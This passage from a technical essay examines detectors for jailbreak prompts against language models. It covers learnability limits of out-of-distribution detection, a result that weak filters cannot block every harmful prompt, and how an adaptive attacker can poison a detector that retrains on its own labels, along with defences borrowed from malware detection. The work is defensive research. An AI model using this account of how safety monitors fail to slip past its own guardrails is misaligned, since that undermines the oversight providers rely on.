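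Tramèr's proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the first step in the formula above. The number of single-character edits between two prompts obeys it, so a detector robust to ten edits implies that a classifier robust to five exists. But a jailbreak can change completely without becoming less harmful, and no accepted distance measures how much its meaning or effect has changed. The proof also starts from an input that the detector already labels correctly. It therefore applies fairly well to disguise but has little bearing on accidental novelty, where the attack is not an altered version of anything in the training data.

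### When can a detector learn to recognize unseen data?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when training on known data can be enough to recognize unseen data. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as the training set grows, for every combination of known and unseen data under consideration.

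"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that out-of-distribution detection is generally not learnable when known and unseen data overlap. Suppose half the known prompts and half the unseen ones fall in the same region, and a detector can separate the rest perfectly. If 10% of incoming prompts are unseen, the detector does best by classifying everything in the shared region as known, with an error of 5%. If 90% are unseen, that choice gives an error of 45%, while classifying the region as unseen gives 5%. The training data contain only known prompts, so the detector cannot learn from them which choice is right.

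Removing the overlap is not always enough. Fang and colleagues show that if the known and unseen data can have any shape as long as they don't overlap, standard neural networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, so the result is not reassuring in practice.

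Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give a more useful condition in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap may not be enough, even when the algorithm can use as much data as it needs, but prove that a fixed gap between known and unseen data makes the task learnable. For example, if every unseen input is more than 2 units from the region of known data, a detector that accepts only inputs within 2 units of a training sample will never accept an unseen one. It will also reject fewer known inputs as the training samples fill their region. If that region is also limited in size, the amount of data needed has an upper limit that can be calculated in advance.

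A new jailbreak family that wasn't designed to evade the detector may, but need not, leave a gap between itself and known prompts in a good representation. An attacker who imitates known prompts is trying to close that gap, and if the attacker succeeds, no amount of known data guarantees detection. The gap can persist only if closing it would also stop the jailbreak from working. Nobody has shown this for any representation of prompts.

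*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can block all the harmful prompts while accepting the innocent ones. The proof uses a contrived model, so it does not show that guardrails must fail on a real chatbot. It also concerns filters that cannot access the model's internals, so it does not directly cover detectors that read activations.

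### Corrupting a detector that retrains on its own labels

Retraining lets an attacker influence the detector. The results of Piet and colleagues suggest that self-training can teach a detector to ignore attacks that it mostly misses. Natural drift does not favor such attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for them and does not need access to the training system.

*ADAPT* (2025) calls a similar process in malware detection self-poisoning. To reduce it, *ADAPT* chooses labels differently for malware and benign programs, because malware usually changes faster, and trains the detector to give more realistic confidence estimates. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) discards labels that are likely to be wrong. It did as well as leading methods that had correct labels for 300 of the new samples. *MORPH* (2024) combines self-training with active learning, in which experts label a few selected samples.

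These safeguards target honest mistakes. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) points out that existing methods for continually updating malware detectors do not consider adversarial robustness. Confidence filters, for example, do not help with attacks that the detector confidently labels as harmless. Human labels help more but are not a complete defense. In experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the attacker supplied all the samples added to the training data, and these could corrupt the malware classifier even though every sample was labeled correctly. Adding more such samples sometimes backfired on the attacker, because the drift detectors learned to treat them as unusual.

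A provider could also get labels from a system that makes different mistakes, such as Active Monitoring, but Piet and colleagues think its false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining. Testing each new version of the detector on a fixed set of human-labeled attacks before deployment would show whether it still detected known families, but not whether retraining had caused it to miss a new one.

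Persist-3 keeps its calibration data fixed, so incoming prompts cannot change which sources it classifies as known. The drawback is that it continues to report a new source as unseen until somebody collects examples and adds them.
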